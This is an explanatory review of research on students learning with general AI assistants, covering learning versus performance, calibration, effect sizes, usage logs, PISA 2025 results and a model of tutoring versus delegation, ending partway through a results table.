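# Learning difficult material with general AI assistants: benefits, false understanding, and ways to check comprehension

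## Learning, performance and the sense of understanding

A general assistant is a conversational AI model offered for any purpose, unlike a tutor built for one course. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples, and students use them heavily. ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million weekly users (Contractor and Reyes, 2026, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*). People of college age send nearly half of its messages, and over a quarter of those messages are about learning. Much of this use is self-directed, meaning the learner decides when to ask, what to ask and when to stop.

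A general AI assistant differs from older study aids mainly in that the learner can respond to an explanation and get a new one. A textbook gives every reader the same account in a fixed order. A traditional search engine returns pages written for other readers, and the learner has to find the relevant passage. An assistant answers the question as the learner put it, and if the learner replies that the second step makes no sense, or that the lecturer used a different notation, the next answer addresses that. The assistant will also solve the problem or write the essay on request, which a textbook cannot do, though a solutions manual comes close.

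Studying with an assistant can increase a student's performance, learning and sense of understanding, and each can increase without the others. Performance is what the student can do with help, such as solving a problem set correctly. Learning is what the student knows or can do later without help. The sense of understanding is the student's own judgement of how well they have learned the material, and it largely determines whether they keep studying.

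Psychologists distinguished learning from performance long before chatbots existed. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning as a relatively permanent change in knowledge or behaviour, and performance as the temporary fluctuations measurable during or straight after practice. Some of the oldest evidence comes from a 1930 experiment in which rats that found no food in a maze kept making errors for ten days. When food appeared on the eleventh day, their errors dropped to about the level of rats that had always found food, so they had been learning the maze even though their behaviour had shown little sign of it.

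The opposite case matters more for students. In *The Shuffling of Mathematics Problems Improves Learning*, Rohrer and Taylor (2007) taught college students to find the volumes of several solids. Some students practised one type of problem at a time, and others practised the types in mixed order. The first group solved more problems during practice, but the mixed group did far better on a test a week later. One likely reason is that students who practise one type at a time don't need to work out which formula each problem calls for.

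People's sense of what they know can differ from both their learning and their performance. Soderstrom and Bjork describe an experiment in which people learned to recognise painters' styles. They identified new paintings better after studying the painters in mixed order than after studying them one at a time. Yet an overwhelming majority said afterwards that studying one painter at a time had helped more. They seem to have taken fluency, the ease with which they processed the material, as a sign that they knew it.

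Contractor and Reyes measured performance, learning and the sense of knowing in a single experiment with AI. In spring 2025 they gave 211 Middlebury College undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Students in randomly chosen rooms could use any AI tool and had ChatGPT open, running OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. The others had the web but no AI. Graders rated the AI group's essays 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale. On a test without AI right after the session, the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other group, which scored 56.3%. A week later the AI group was 3.9 points ahead of the other group's 50.0%, a gap just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But both times, the two groups rated their own knowledge of the topic almost the same on a scale from 0 to 10.

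In a proof-writing course at Carnegie Mellon University, AI tools improved homework performance without a detectable gain in learning. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, randomly assigned 153 students to receive a course chatbot and a tool for feedback on draft proofs after either the first or the second midterm. Both tools ran on GPT-4o, with the slower o1-preview as an option for feedback. While only the early group had access, its homework scores were 2.56 points higher. The groups did not differ significantly on the next exam, which everyone took without AI. The comparison is loose because the researchers did not hold study time equal and the later group could use other AI tools at home.

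### Retention, transfer and the unaided test

Tests can measure two parts of learning, retention and transfer. Pan and Bjork (2020) describe retention as maintaining knowledge and skills over weeks, months and years, and transfer as the ability to apply them in situations that differ from those in training. Suppose a student learns Bayes' rule from an example about medical screening. If she can still solve a screening problem three weeks later, she has retained the rule. If she recognizes, without being told, that it also applies to a question about spam filters, she has transferred it. Students often remember a formula but do not think to use it on new kinds of problems.

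Only an unaided test, taken without the assistant, notes or the internet, can show either one. If the student can use the assistant, a correct answer may come from the student, the model or both, and the score does not show how much each contributed.

Testing after a delay is better still. Soderstrom and Bjork distinguish how easily a person can recall something at the moment from how firmly it is connected to everything else the person knows. A test five minutes after studying measures a good deal of that momentary ease, which fades. People rarely allow for the fading. In one experiment Soderstrom and Bjork review, learners predicted they would recall the same number of word pairs immediately, after a day and after a week, but actual recall fell steeply.

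The later test is also preferable in AI experiments because students may break the rules on the immediate one. On Contractor and Reyes's immediate test, students who had just been using ChatGPT admitted to breaking the rules more often than the others. Excluding everyone who admitted it cut the AI group's advantage by nearly half. No one broke the rules on the test a week later.

### Calibration and relative accuracy

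Calibration is how closely a learner's judgement of their own knowledge matches their test result. Its simplest measure is bias:

bias = average predicted score − actual score

Suppose a student studies thermodynamics for an evening and expects to get 80% on a closed-book quiz, but gets 60%. His bias is 80 − 60 = +20 percentage points, and a positive bias means overconfidence. If he had expected 50%, his bias would have been −10 points, which is underconfidence.

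People's estimates of their own performance can have a real bias in either direction. In *Unskilled and unaware*, a study of 653 people who sat an exam, the average estimate was 78.5 and the average score 67.8, a bias of +10.7. Contractor and Reyes found underestimation: after the test in the second week, both groups guessed that they had answered 37% to 38% of the questions correctly, when the true average was 51%. The way people study seems to matter as well. In *Performance Expectancies Moderate the Effectiveness of More or Less Generative Activities*, pupils who studied worked examples overestimated their scores by 7.8 points on average, while pupils who solved problems themselves overestimated theirs by only 1.0. A solution from an assistant looks much like a worked example, though that experiment did not involve AI.

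Bias matters because learners act on it. *How sure am I?* (2026) points out that readers who fail to notice that they have not understood a passage are less inclined to reread it. In a survey of 472 college students cited by Soderstrom and Bjork, 64% said that they do not go back to material once they feel they have mastered it. Maier (2026), in *Self-Evaluation in AI-Assisted Cognition*, argues that good AI-assisted work can also mislead users about their own competence. Her argument is conceptual and untested, but it gives a reason to collect learners' predictions and test scores separately from their homework marks.

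Bias alone can mislead, because it averages over everything a learner has studied. Relative accuracy is whether the learner can tell which topics they know better and which worse. Two invented students take the same test on four topics and happen to get the same scores:

| Topic | Actual score | Ana's prediction | Ben's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| Heat engines | 50 | 70 | 60 |
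| Ideal gases | 70 | 90 | 65 |
| Temperature | 80 | 100 | 45 |
| Average | 60 | 80 | 60 |

Ana has a bias of +20 and Ben has a bias of zero, but Ana is in a better position to plan her revision because she ranks the topics in the right order. She will start with entropy, her weakest topic, while Ben will start with temperature, the topic he knows best. Researchers often measure ranking accuracy with a statistic called gamma. They count the pairs of topics that the learner ranks correctly, subtract the pairs ranked wrongly, and divide by the total number of pairs. Ana ranks all six pairs correctly, for a gamma of +1. Ben ranks one correctly and five wrongly, for a gamma of −0.67.

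In *Unskilled and unaware*, the correlation between estimated and actual scores was 0.49, so people who expected higher scores tended to score higher. But a correlation between people does not show whether any one of them could have picked out their own weak topics.

Few studies of learning with AI measure either kind of accuracy. *Metacognition in AI-Supported Second Language Learning*, a review of 60 studies published between 2016 and 2026, found one that did, and it used a diagnostic feedback system rather than generative AI.

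### Effects in standard deviations

Because studies use different tests, researchers convert the difference between groups into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out a group's scores are. Suppose a class's exam scores follow a bell curve with an average of 60 points and an SD of 10, so about two thirds of the students score between 50 and 70. If a similar class that studied with an assistant averages 62, the effect is (62 − 60) ÷ 10 = 0.2 SD. A gain of that size would move a student from the middle of the first class to above about 58% of classmates.

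An effect of 0.2 SD is respectable in education. Contractor and Reyes cite a median effect of 0.10 SD across 747 randomised trials with standardised tests, and they found effects of 0.28 SD on the immediate test and 0.21 SD a week later. The comparison makes their results look somewhat better than they are, since scores on a short quiz about a topic students have just studied are usually easier to raise than scores on a standardised exam.

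An effect measured in SD also depends on how spread out the scores are. Contractor and Reyes's effect fell by almost half over the week in percentage points, from 7.2 to 3.9, but by only a quarter in SD. Scores on the second test were less spread out, probably because it had ten questions and the first had five. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils and estimate that taking up AI lowered their monthly exam scores by 1.4 SD. They average each pupil's marks over seven to nine subjects, which evens out the highs and lows and roughly halves the spread. Measured against the spread within a single subject, the same loss is about 0.7 SD, which is still very large.

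A large effect size is also weak evidence of learning if students had the assistant during the test. One widely cited meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) found that ChatGPT and similar tools improved academic performance by about 0.7 standard deviations. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) argues that this probably reflects success on the immediate task. *The Wrong Test* (Cardoso-Silva, 2026) reports that, of the 51 studies behind the estimate, nine let students use ChatGPT in the assessment, 33 did not report whether they did, and only nine clearly ruled it out. A journal has since retracted another meta-analysis that credited ChatGPT with improving learning, as 404 Media reported in *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*.

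### Comparison groups and equal study time

Students who study usually improve, with or without AI. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the group without AI went from 30.6% correct before the session to 56.3% after it. Without this comparison group, the researchers might have credited the assistant with the AI group's entire gain of over 30 points, though only about 7 of those points are associated with AI access. Random assignment also matters, because students who choose to use an assistant may differ from those who do not, in diligence or in how badly they are stuck.

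A student can learn more per minute with an assistant and still learn less overall if she studies for less time. The total is roughly the amount learned per minute multiplied by the number of minutes. Suppose a student working alone gains half a point on a later test for each minute of study and works for 60 minutes, which gives 30 points. With an assistant she gains 0.6 points a minute, but she finishes the problem set after 40 minutes and stops. That gives 24 points, a fifth less than she gained alone. She would have had to study for 50 minutes to reach 30 points.

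Contractor and Reyes designed their experiment to isolate the amount learned per minute. Both groups had a 35-minute limit and used about 33 minutes. The result is good evidence that half an hour with an assistant can teach more than half an hour without one. It does not show how much people learn in ordinary study, when nobody sets a minimum study time.

Two large observational studies suggest that outside the laboratory, students often spend less time on their work when AI is available. One of them, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to work on inside the platform. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9%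 relative to graph problems. On supervised retention tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems, a drop that would take a student from 60% correct to about 53%. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose sharply. The records don't show who used AI or which model they used, and the retention estimate is imprecise, but it is hard to think of a cause other than AI use that would lower supervised results while raising unsupervised ones.

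Strömberg and colleagues knew which pupils used AI because the pupils reported when they had started. Most used Chinese assistants such as Doubao and DeepSeek. Compared with pupils who never took up AI, users' homework scores rose by 18%, their time per assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes, and their closed-book exam scores fell by 20% within six months. The drop in exam scores was mainly among the 81% of users who finished their homework very quickly and got high marks on it. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well in exams. Because pupils chose how long to work, some other difference between them may explain the exam results, although those who kept up their homework time had not been stronger pupils beforehand.

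## What students ask assistants to do with lectures and textbooks

The Chinese pupils who rushed through their homework with AI probably asked for different things than those who took their time, though both groups had much the same assistants. Most student requests about a lecture, a textbook or a problem set fall into seven kinds, shown here with invented examples.

| Request | Example | Work left to the student |
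|---|---|---|
| Explain a concept | Ask why entropy rises when a gas expands into a vacuum | Follow the explanation and connect it to the course |
| Simplify a passage | Paste a paragraph of Kant and ask for plain English | Go back and read the original |
| Summarise a reading | Upload a 30-page chapter and ask for the main points | Notice what the summary leaves out |
| Work a problem | Photograph a circuit and ask for the current | Study the steps, or copy them |
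| Check an answer | Type in an integral and its solution and ask if it is right | Solve the integral first |
| Draft text | Ask for 500 words on the causes of the First World War | Edit the text, or hand it in |
| Make practice questions | Upload lecture slides and ask for ten exam questions | Answer the questions |

Students who make the same kind of request can do very different amounts of work. Someone who asks for a worked solution may copy it in ten seconds or spend half an hour finding out why each step holds. Still, a student needs an answer before asking for a check, but only the essay title to ask for a draft.

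*MonitrLLM* (2026) sorts students' chats using separate labels for explanation, summarising, coding and writing, and Contractor and Reyes used similar labels for the prompts in their experiment. A label for a whole conversation records only what the user mainly wanted, so a student who asks what a p-value is and then has the assistant do the exercise may count only as seeking an explanation.

### A session on sample variance

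Suppose a statistics student is reading about sample variance, which measures how spread out a set of numbers is. Her textbook tells her to square each observation's distance from the sample mean, add up the squares, and divide by n − 1, where n is the number of observations. Two pages earlier she divided by n to get the mean, so she pastes the line into ChatGPT and asks why it is n − 1 here.

The assistant replies that deviations from the sample mean always add to zero. If the observations are 2, 4 and 9, the mean is 5 and the deviations are −3, −1 and +4. Once the first two are known, the third must be +4. Only n − 1 deviations are therefore free to vary, and statisticians call that number the degrees of freedom. Dividing by it corrects for having estimated the mean from the same data.

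She asks one follow-up question, whether she loses a degree of freedom because she had to calculate the mean first. The assistant says yes and adds that she would have divided by n if she had known the population mean. She writes "n − 1 because of degrees of freedom" in the margin and moves on to the standard deviation. The exchange takes about three minutes.

The assistant's answers were correct, and she didn't have to wait for office hours to get them. Her follow-up was also good because she put the idea into her own words and found out whether she had it right. But she did not notice a gap in the explanation, which shows that only n − 1 deviations are free but doesn't explain why dividing by this number is the right correction. She has not checked with numbers that dividing by n makes the variance too small on average, and neither she nor anyone reading the chat can tell whether she will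 be able to explain the rule next week.

### What chat logs contain

*From Retrieval to Synthesis*, a 2026 study of students' ChatGPT histories, found that information seeking was the most common use. It quotes prompts such as "Can you explain bernoulli random variables?" and "explain what actor-network theory means in the easiest way". The second also asks for a simple explanation. The information-seeking category also includes applied problem solving and some answer checking, so its size does not show that requests to explain a concept outnumbered the rest.

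Students working on exercises or assignments mostly ask how to do them. *How Do I ...?* (2026) found that procedural questions were the most common type in two sets of chats. In one, 41 engineering students at a UK university used a chatbot running Gemini 2.0 Flash for fluid mechanics exercises. In the other, 203 computer science students in the United States used a chatbot based on GPT-4o-mini for Python assignments that counted towards their grade. The engineering students could open the solutions at any time, so they had little reason to use the chatbot just to get an answer. They may have wanted a step explained, or found it easier to ask than to read the solution.

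In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 score 500 conversations from four courses. Where the assistant was unrestricted, 92% of conversations were mainly answer-seeking and 2% were exploratory. Where the tool guided students with questions and hints, 66.5% were mainly answer-seeking and 15.5% were exploratory.

The 92% figure needs careful interpretation. The unrestricted chats appear to come from the same American course that supplied half of the material for *How Do I ...?*, so many of these "answer-seeking" students may have been asking how to carry out a step. The tool that gave students past exam questions to practise on also received the lowest marks for learning, although this is a sensible way to revise. The paper's abstract describes students pasting in assignment questions, but the human raters, who read about half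 of the conversations, saw no sign of this in 81% of those they read.

On average, nearly half of a semester's use of the optional tools fell in a single week, and 60% of one biochemistry tool's use fell in one exam week. Students spread their use of the unrestricted assistant, which their course had built into weekly assignments, much more evenly.

Younger pupils may turn to AI for answers less often. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that, in the ALEKS mathematics records that Rismanchian and colleagues analysed, time spent on word problems fell after ChatGPT's release by 31% among high-school students, by 9% among middle-school pupils and hardly at all among fifth-graders.

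The companies that run the assistants have far larger logs. OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (August 2026) reports more than 460 million coursework messages a week in the United States at the height of the school year and more than 180 million a week in summer. The number rises on Sunday evenings. The report also counts up to 70 million conversations a week in which people of all ages tested themselves. Of these, 63% included a request to check an answer, 58% contained the learner's own attempt and 51% included a request for practice. These percentages cover only conversations that OpenAI identified as self-testing, so they don't show how often students test themselves. OpenAI says it does not yet know how much of the wider coursework traffic is productive practice and how much is a search for quick answers.

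In its June report, Anthropic (2026) classified conversations with its assistant Claude by what they produced. Among coursework conversations, 21% produced a document or report, 20% an explanation, 11% educational materials and 6% an academic paper. People who study for their own interest may be counted under personal use, where explanations were the most common output, at 25%. Across all kinds of conversation, Claude's replies took about one more year of education to understand than the prompts did. Part of that gap may come from people typing tersely, but a student who wants a passage made simpler may have to ask for that.

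These figures vary with the time of year and with who uses the product. Coursework fell from 19% of Claude conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, partly because of winter breaks, according to Anthropic's March report (2026). In a 2025 analysis, computer science students made up 38.6% of Claude's student users but only 5.4% of American students, according to The Decoder's *Students delegate higher-level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds*.

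### How often students question the answer

Students often ask an assistant to check their work, but their chats show few signs that they check its replies. *What the submission does not show* (2026) found only four prompts in university students' mathematics chats that rejected a reply outright. Students more often expressed doubt by asking for clarification, much as the statistics student did, and a count of outright rejections would miss these requests. No student in these chats asked the assistant to point them to another source, such as the textbook or a classmate, even when its replies were too advanced for them.

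Session length varies widely. For *AI in the Wild* (2026), 269 students on a Fourier analysis course submitted 602 chats. These averaged about nine turns, with a standard deviation of nearly eight, so an exchange as short as the one about sample variance would not be unusual. The students submitted the chats themselves and may have left out any that made them look bad.

A chat log also omits whatever the student thinks without typing. In *Mapping the Distribution and Depth of Metacognitive Processes in Generative AI-Assisted Learning*, Li and Liu (2026) asked 79 Chinese undergraduates to think aloud while they planned a lesson with DeepSeek-V3 for 90 minutes, and coded the speech and the chats separately. In both, students checked progress or quality less often than they made plans or revisions. When they did check, they gave explicit criteria and reasons more often in speech than in typing.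 Silent checking must therefore be more common than logs show.

Advice on how to use AI may help students a little. In an undergraduate statistics experiment, *Beyond Access* (2026) compared students who received rules for using an AI model with students who could use it as they pleased. Students in both groups commonly asked the model to explain concepts. Only 26% of the guided students followed the rule on active learning, compared with 11% of the others, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

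Polished output may make people less critical. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 Claude conversations with all kinds of users from one week in January. When Claude produced something like a document or code, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. Anthropic can't rule out that they checked outside the conversation, for example by running the code.

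### What students report

Surveys can cover what logs miss, including whether students regret how they use AI. *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (O'Brien, Ellis et al., September 2026) surveyed physics students at Virginia Tech, most of them in their first year. Of the 52 who answered every question, 60% used AI at least weekly for hints, 58% for conceptual explanations and 50% for solutions. 53% said they got solutions from AI more often than was good for their learning, and 59% thought they should ask it for practice problems more often. Majorities gave convenience (71%) and deadlines (65%) as likely reasons for using it.

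About 77% of the students agreed that AI could help them learn by checking their work, but only 54% thought it could do so accurately. Asked whether getting help on a problem could give them false confidence, 58% agreed when the help came from AI and 27% when it came from an instructor.

The instructors then let the class experience this directly. Students used an assistant of their choice, including ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude and Gemini, to learn how to solve a Doppler effect problem, in which the pitch changes as a listener moves towards a source of sound. Nearly all got it right, and most rated their understanding at 7 or higher out of 10. They then tried a problem in which the source moved instead, using notes but no AI. Most got it wrong, and many of them were confident in their answers.

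The two cases look alike but need different formulas. If a listener approaches a still source at a tenth of the speed of sound, the pitch rises by 10%. If the source approaches a still listener at that speed, the pitch rises by 11%, because a moving source squeezes the sound waves together. The exercise shows that students can give themselves high marks after a successful session and fail on a close variation minutes later. It had no comparison group, so it does not show that a textbook or a lecturer would have prepared the class better.

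After the lesson, which also covered how the models work and research on their effects, 88% agreed that AI help could leave them falsely confident. Only 42 students took the second survey, and it was anonymous, so the researchers could not match each student's answers across the two surveys. Some of the rise may therefore reflect which students stayed.

A larger survey from China found heavier use and similar worries. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *超九成受访大学生将AI作为“全能学伴”*, a July article in China Youth Daily, that 47% of the 1,032 university students surveyed used AI for study almost every day. Students used it for homework (65%), coursework such as organising notes and clearing up difficult points (62%), class preparation (53%) and exam revision (45%).

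Of the respondents, 62% said they wrote the core of their work themselves, 27% said they heavily revised a first draft written by AI, and 11% said they used AI text with few or no changes. The last figure is probably low, because people tend to understate habits that could get them into trouble. The newspaper does not say how it recruited its respondents.

In the same survey, 57% reported AI answers that were wrong or out of date, and 47% felt that relying too much on AI had left their understanding shallow. One literature student, whom the newspaper calls Zhou Yuzhi, uses an assistant to pick out likely exam topics from her textbook chapters. While she was studying classical Chinese, it confused the uses of two kinds of function word, contradicting the textbook. She would have lost marks in the exam if she had memorised the assistant's version.

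### PISA 2025

The largest survey is part of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), in which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tests 15-year-olds in science, mathematics and reading. The 2025 round covered more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies, and was the first to ask about AI chatbots. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports how students used AI for four purposes. The most common was "to help me learn", followed by researching a new topic, drafting text for assignments and summarising a set reading. On average across OECD countries, 14% of students never or almost never used AI for any of them. The share was almost 40% in Japan and 4% in Vietnam, according to *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns*, a Bloomberg story in The Star.

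Students who never or almost never had AI draft their assignments scored 509 in science, and those who did so daily or almost daily scored 481. The OECD adjusted both scores for social background by estimating what each group would score if its students came from similar homes. The 28-point gap is a little under 0.3 standard deviations, since PISA scores have a standard deviation of roughly 100 points.

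The pattern differs for use "to help me learn". After the same adjustment, weekly users scored about as well as non-users, while daily users and those who used AI twice a month or less scored lower. The OECD describes weekly users and non-users as performing at a similar level, although Bloomberg reported that weekly users outscored everyone else.

These are associations, and the OECD does not claim that AI use caused the lower scores. PISA tests each student once, so nobody knows how students who draft with chatbots every day would have scored without them. 15-year-olds who find writing hard have more reason than their stronger classmates to have a chatbot draft an essay, and similar students would probably have scored lower before 2022 as well.

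Social background does not explain the non-users' lead, because they come on average from poorer homes than users, and students from poorer homes usually score lower. Some may lack a good device, a reliable connection or a paid account. Their habits may explain part of the lead. Students who do not use AI for summaries, research or drafts report seeking help more than occasional users do, so some may ask a teacher instead.

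The OECD analysed each purpose separately, so the non-users in each comparison include students who use AI for other purposes as well as the 14% who avoid it altogether. For example, a student who asks AI for explanations every evening but never has it write her essays counts as a non-user for drafting. The questionnaire also had no item for working problems, checking answers or making practice questions, so a student who has a chatbot solve his physics homework and one who asks it why the sample variance uses n − 1 could both tick "to help me learn".

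After accounting for the social background of students and schools, the OECD found no link on average between science scores and lessons that regularly asked students to assess AI-generated information. Among daily AI users, students who had such lessons scored 13 points higher in science before this adjustment, but advantaged students get them more often.

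## How explanations on request can improve learning

An explanation helps most when it supplies the one thing a student is missing. For example, a chemistry student may read that the logarithm of the concentration falls linearly over time in a first-order reaction, but have forgotten what a logarithm is. His textbook assumes he knows. An assistant can explain logarithms in two minutes, using the reaction he is studying as the example, and he can then return to the textbook.

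This works because he knows that logarithms are the problem. A student who is further behind may know only that she doesn't understand the page. If she asks the assistant to explain first-order reactions, the answer will probably use logarithms again, since nothing in her message suggests that she needs help with them. She could ask a better question if she found the last part of the chapter she understood, but that is hard in a subject she barely knows.

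Students studying at home with an assistant can also get an answer as soon as they are confused. In a lecture, a student may have to wait until the end to ask, and by then she may have forgotten exactly what confused her. Quick answers are a drawback if she asks before trying to work anything out herself, because the answer then replaces the attempt.

A second wording or a worked example can help when the textbook's explanation fails. Many people find Bayes' rule easier to understand with 1,000 imaginary patients than with symbols. But a beginner may not be able to tell which differences between two explanations matter. If one answer defines the variance as the square of the standard deviation and the next defines it as the average squared distance from the mean, she may think these are different quantities.

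Some students keep quiet in class because they are afraid of asking something stupid, and an assistant lets them ask in private as often as they like. But then the teacher doesn't hear their questions. A good teacher may notice that a question about step four comes from a mistake in step one, and can explain a point again to the whole class if several students ask about it. Contractor and Reyes's experiment cannot show how much this privacy helps, because their students without AI also worked alone at a computer.

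An assistant can also free time for reading by taking over small jobs, such as finding a definition. This helps only if the student spends the saved time reading and the jobs were teaching her little. Having the assistant draft an essay is a doubtful case, because many people work out what they think by writing.

### Explanations against bare answers

The effect of an explanation is easiest to isolate when researchers control what each learner reads. Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) did this in *Math Education With Large Language Models*, an experiment with about 1,200 people whose design they registered in advance. Everyone practised on problems like those in the SAT, the American college admissions test, and then answered similar new problems unaided. Some people saw only the correct answers to the practice problems, while others also saw an explanation by OpenAI's GPT-4, either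 in its default style or under instructions to teach like a human tutor. Within each group, some people had to try a problem before seeing the answer, and the rest saw the answer first.

People who saw explanations did better on the unaided test than people who saw only answers. Explanations helped most when people had tried the problems first, but they also helped those who had not. Jake Hofman, one of the researchers, said in a talk about the study that the tutoring instructions seemed to add a small further gain, but the evidence for this was weaker.

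An explanation can teach a method that the answer alone doesn't show. For problems that give the sum and difference of two unknown numbers, GPT-4 had instructions to suggest starting from half the sum and dividing the difference equally between the two numbers. If the numbers add up to 20 and differ by 6, you start at 10 and go 3 up and 3 down, which gives 13 and 7. According to EdTech Evolved's *Research Roundup*, a blog post by an education company about the study's first version, about half of the people who saw an explanation used its strategy on the test, while 72% of those who saw only answers guessed or used some other approach.

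The experiment was a favourable test for explanations. EdTech Evolved reports that the participants were online workers who did two practice problems, played a game for a minute and then took a two-question test, so the study did not measure what they remembered days later. A bare answer is also a weak comparison, because a textbook with worked solutions would have explained the method. People with an explanation had more to read, so some of the gain may have come from spending longer on each problem. GPT-4 had written the explanations in advance, so participants did not have to think of a question to ask.

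In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues gave some people explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. These people learned less than those who saw correct explanations but more than those who saw only the correct answer. An explanation can presumably teach a sound method even if its arithmetic is wrong. One with a wrong method would probably do more harm.

### Beginners and prior knowledge

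Outside such experiments, learners have to come up with their own questions, which is harder for beginners. Contractor and Reyes describe an experiment by Hou and colleagues in which 95 undergraduates with no coursework in construction reviewed material on construction engineering. One group had only the lecture slides, a second could use an AI assistant as they wished, and a third used the same assistant with a structured sequence of prompts. On an unaided test, the group with free use scored 0.09 SD above the slides group, while the group with the prompts scored 0.86 SD above it. The result fits the idea that beginners struggle to think of useful questions, though the sample was small and the prompts may also have made students work harder.

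Beginners also find it harder to judge the answers. Mahmoud (2026), in *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education*, reviews research on novice programmers, including a study by Prather and colleagues in which stronger novices could ignore an assistant's poor suggestions, but the suggestions could lead those already struggling further off course. Mahmoud argues that fluent output may be most persuasive to the people least able to challenge it.

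But the students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment were also beginners, and on average they gained from AI. Before the session, they rated their knowledge of the topic at 1.5 out of 10 and answered 30% of the questions correctly. They were, however, strong students at a selective college, with an average SAT score of 1386 out of 1600. Everyone also received an introductory text of about 1,300 words, which would have given them the vocabulary to ask questions. Someone who uses a chatbot without such a text is at a disadvantage.

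General academic ability may matter in addition to knowledge of the topic. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Contractor and Reyes reported that gains tended to be larger for students with higher college grades and SAT scores, so access to AI might widen gaps between students. That pattern is uncertain because each quarter of the sample had only about 50 students.

Studies of working adults do not settle whether AI assistance improves learning. Contractor and Reyes cite one experiment in which an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. In another, adults with less education kept some of their gains on a follow-up task without AI.

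Few studies measure what learners know or can do beforehand. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics teaching that is updated every two months. Only three of the 37 studies in its November version measured students' general abilities beforehand, and none measured how well students already understood AI. In a review of the evidence, Microsoft (2025) advises against introducing generative AI before students have mastered the basics of a subject. This advice is sensible where the assistant would do the exercises that teach those basics, but the Middlebury result suggests that it is too strict for a capable student with a good text.

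### Contractor and Reyes's experiment

Contractor and Reyes let students ask whatever they liked, which is closer to ordinary study. Their AI group scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher on the unaided test straight after the session and 3.9 points (0.21 SD) higher a week later. Students earned lottery tickets for correct answers and for good essays, so they had a reason to learn as well as to write well. They did not know about the second test in advance. Only 5% looked anything up during the week, and none said they had studied.

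About 70% of the students with access used the AI, sending around six prompts each. If only these students benefited, using AI raised scores by 10.4 points on the first test and 5.5 on the second. Explanations were the most common request. Of all the students with access, 56% asked for an explanation, 29% for a draft, 23% for edits and 16% for a summary of the reading.

Claude Fable 5.1, an AI model, and human graders with postgraduate degrees rated each essay without knowing who had used AI. The AI group's first essays, written with the assistant, scored 0.34 SD higher. That gain could have come from the students or from the chatbot, since software that detects AI writing flagged 22 percentage points more of the AI group's text. A week later, everyone wrote another essay on the same topic in 20 minutes without help. The AI group's essays were still 0.24 SD better overall, although a gap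 that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if AI had no effect. The clearest improvement was in the use of evidence and examples, at 0.35 SD, which suggests that the students had remembered facts they could use in their arguments.

Students without AI spent 53% of the session on writing and related work such as note-taking, and 44% on reading and searching. Those with AI shifted about five percentage points of their time from writing and related work to reading and searching, which is only a minute and a half of a 33-minute session. The 7.2-point gain was equal to what the control group would learn in about nine more minutes of study. So most of the gain probably came from learning more in each minute of reading, and only a little from the extra time. The AI group also enjoyed the work slightly more, by 0.6 points on a ten-point scale.

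After the second test, students who had not used AI guessed that it would have raised their own scores by 25.5 points, more than six times the measured effect of 3.9 points. Students who had access to AI guessed 3.0 points.

### Gains from tutoring, losses from delegation

To explain these results, Contractor and Reyes built an economic model of a student who divides her effort between reading and writing, both of which add to her knowledge. The quality of her essay depends on her writing effort and her knowledge. She values knowledge and a good essay, but prefers to exert less effort.

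AI enters the model in two ways. As a tutor, it makes each unit of reading effort produce more knowledge, which also makes reading more worthwhile, so she reads more. As a writer, it can replace her essay with one of its own. Once she delegates the essay, nothing she learns or writes can improve it, so she has less reason to do either. The effect of AI on what she learns is therefore a gain minus two losses:

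change in knowledge = gain from tutoring − learning that her own essay would have produced − part of the tutoring gain that she forgoes by reading less

Contractor and Reyes illustrate the model by setting every quantity except the tutoring gain to one, in which case a student without AI ends up with 5 units of knowledge. If AI tutoring makes reading 50% more productive, a student who still writes her own essay gains 2.5 units and reaches 7.5. If she delegates the essay, she loses the 3 units she would have learned by writing it and 1.25 units of the tutoring gain, which leaves her with 3.25, less than she would have had without AI. Tutoring would have to make reading twice as productive just to bring her back to 5. These numbers are arbitrary, and with others a student who delegates could still learn more than she would without AI.

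In the model, a student may delegate an essay to AI even when she would have written a better one herself, because it saves her time and effort. The more she values knowledge, the less likely she is to delegate. Contractor and Reyes take this as a lesson about incentives, because students who mainly want a grade used to learn something while earning it and may now be able to get it without learning.

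Under the model, students who delegate to the AI should hand in good essays but lose that advantage without it, while students who use it as a tutor should keep what they learned. To check this, a research assistant read the chat logs and sorted the students by how they had used ChatGPT. The table compares each group with the students who had no AI, in standard deviations.

| Use of AI | Students | First test | First essay (AI allowed) | Test a week later | Essay a week later |
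|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For explanations or feedback | 46 | +0.34 | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| Both explanations and writing | 20 | +0.58 | +0.89 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| To do the writing | 7 | +0.29 | +1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

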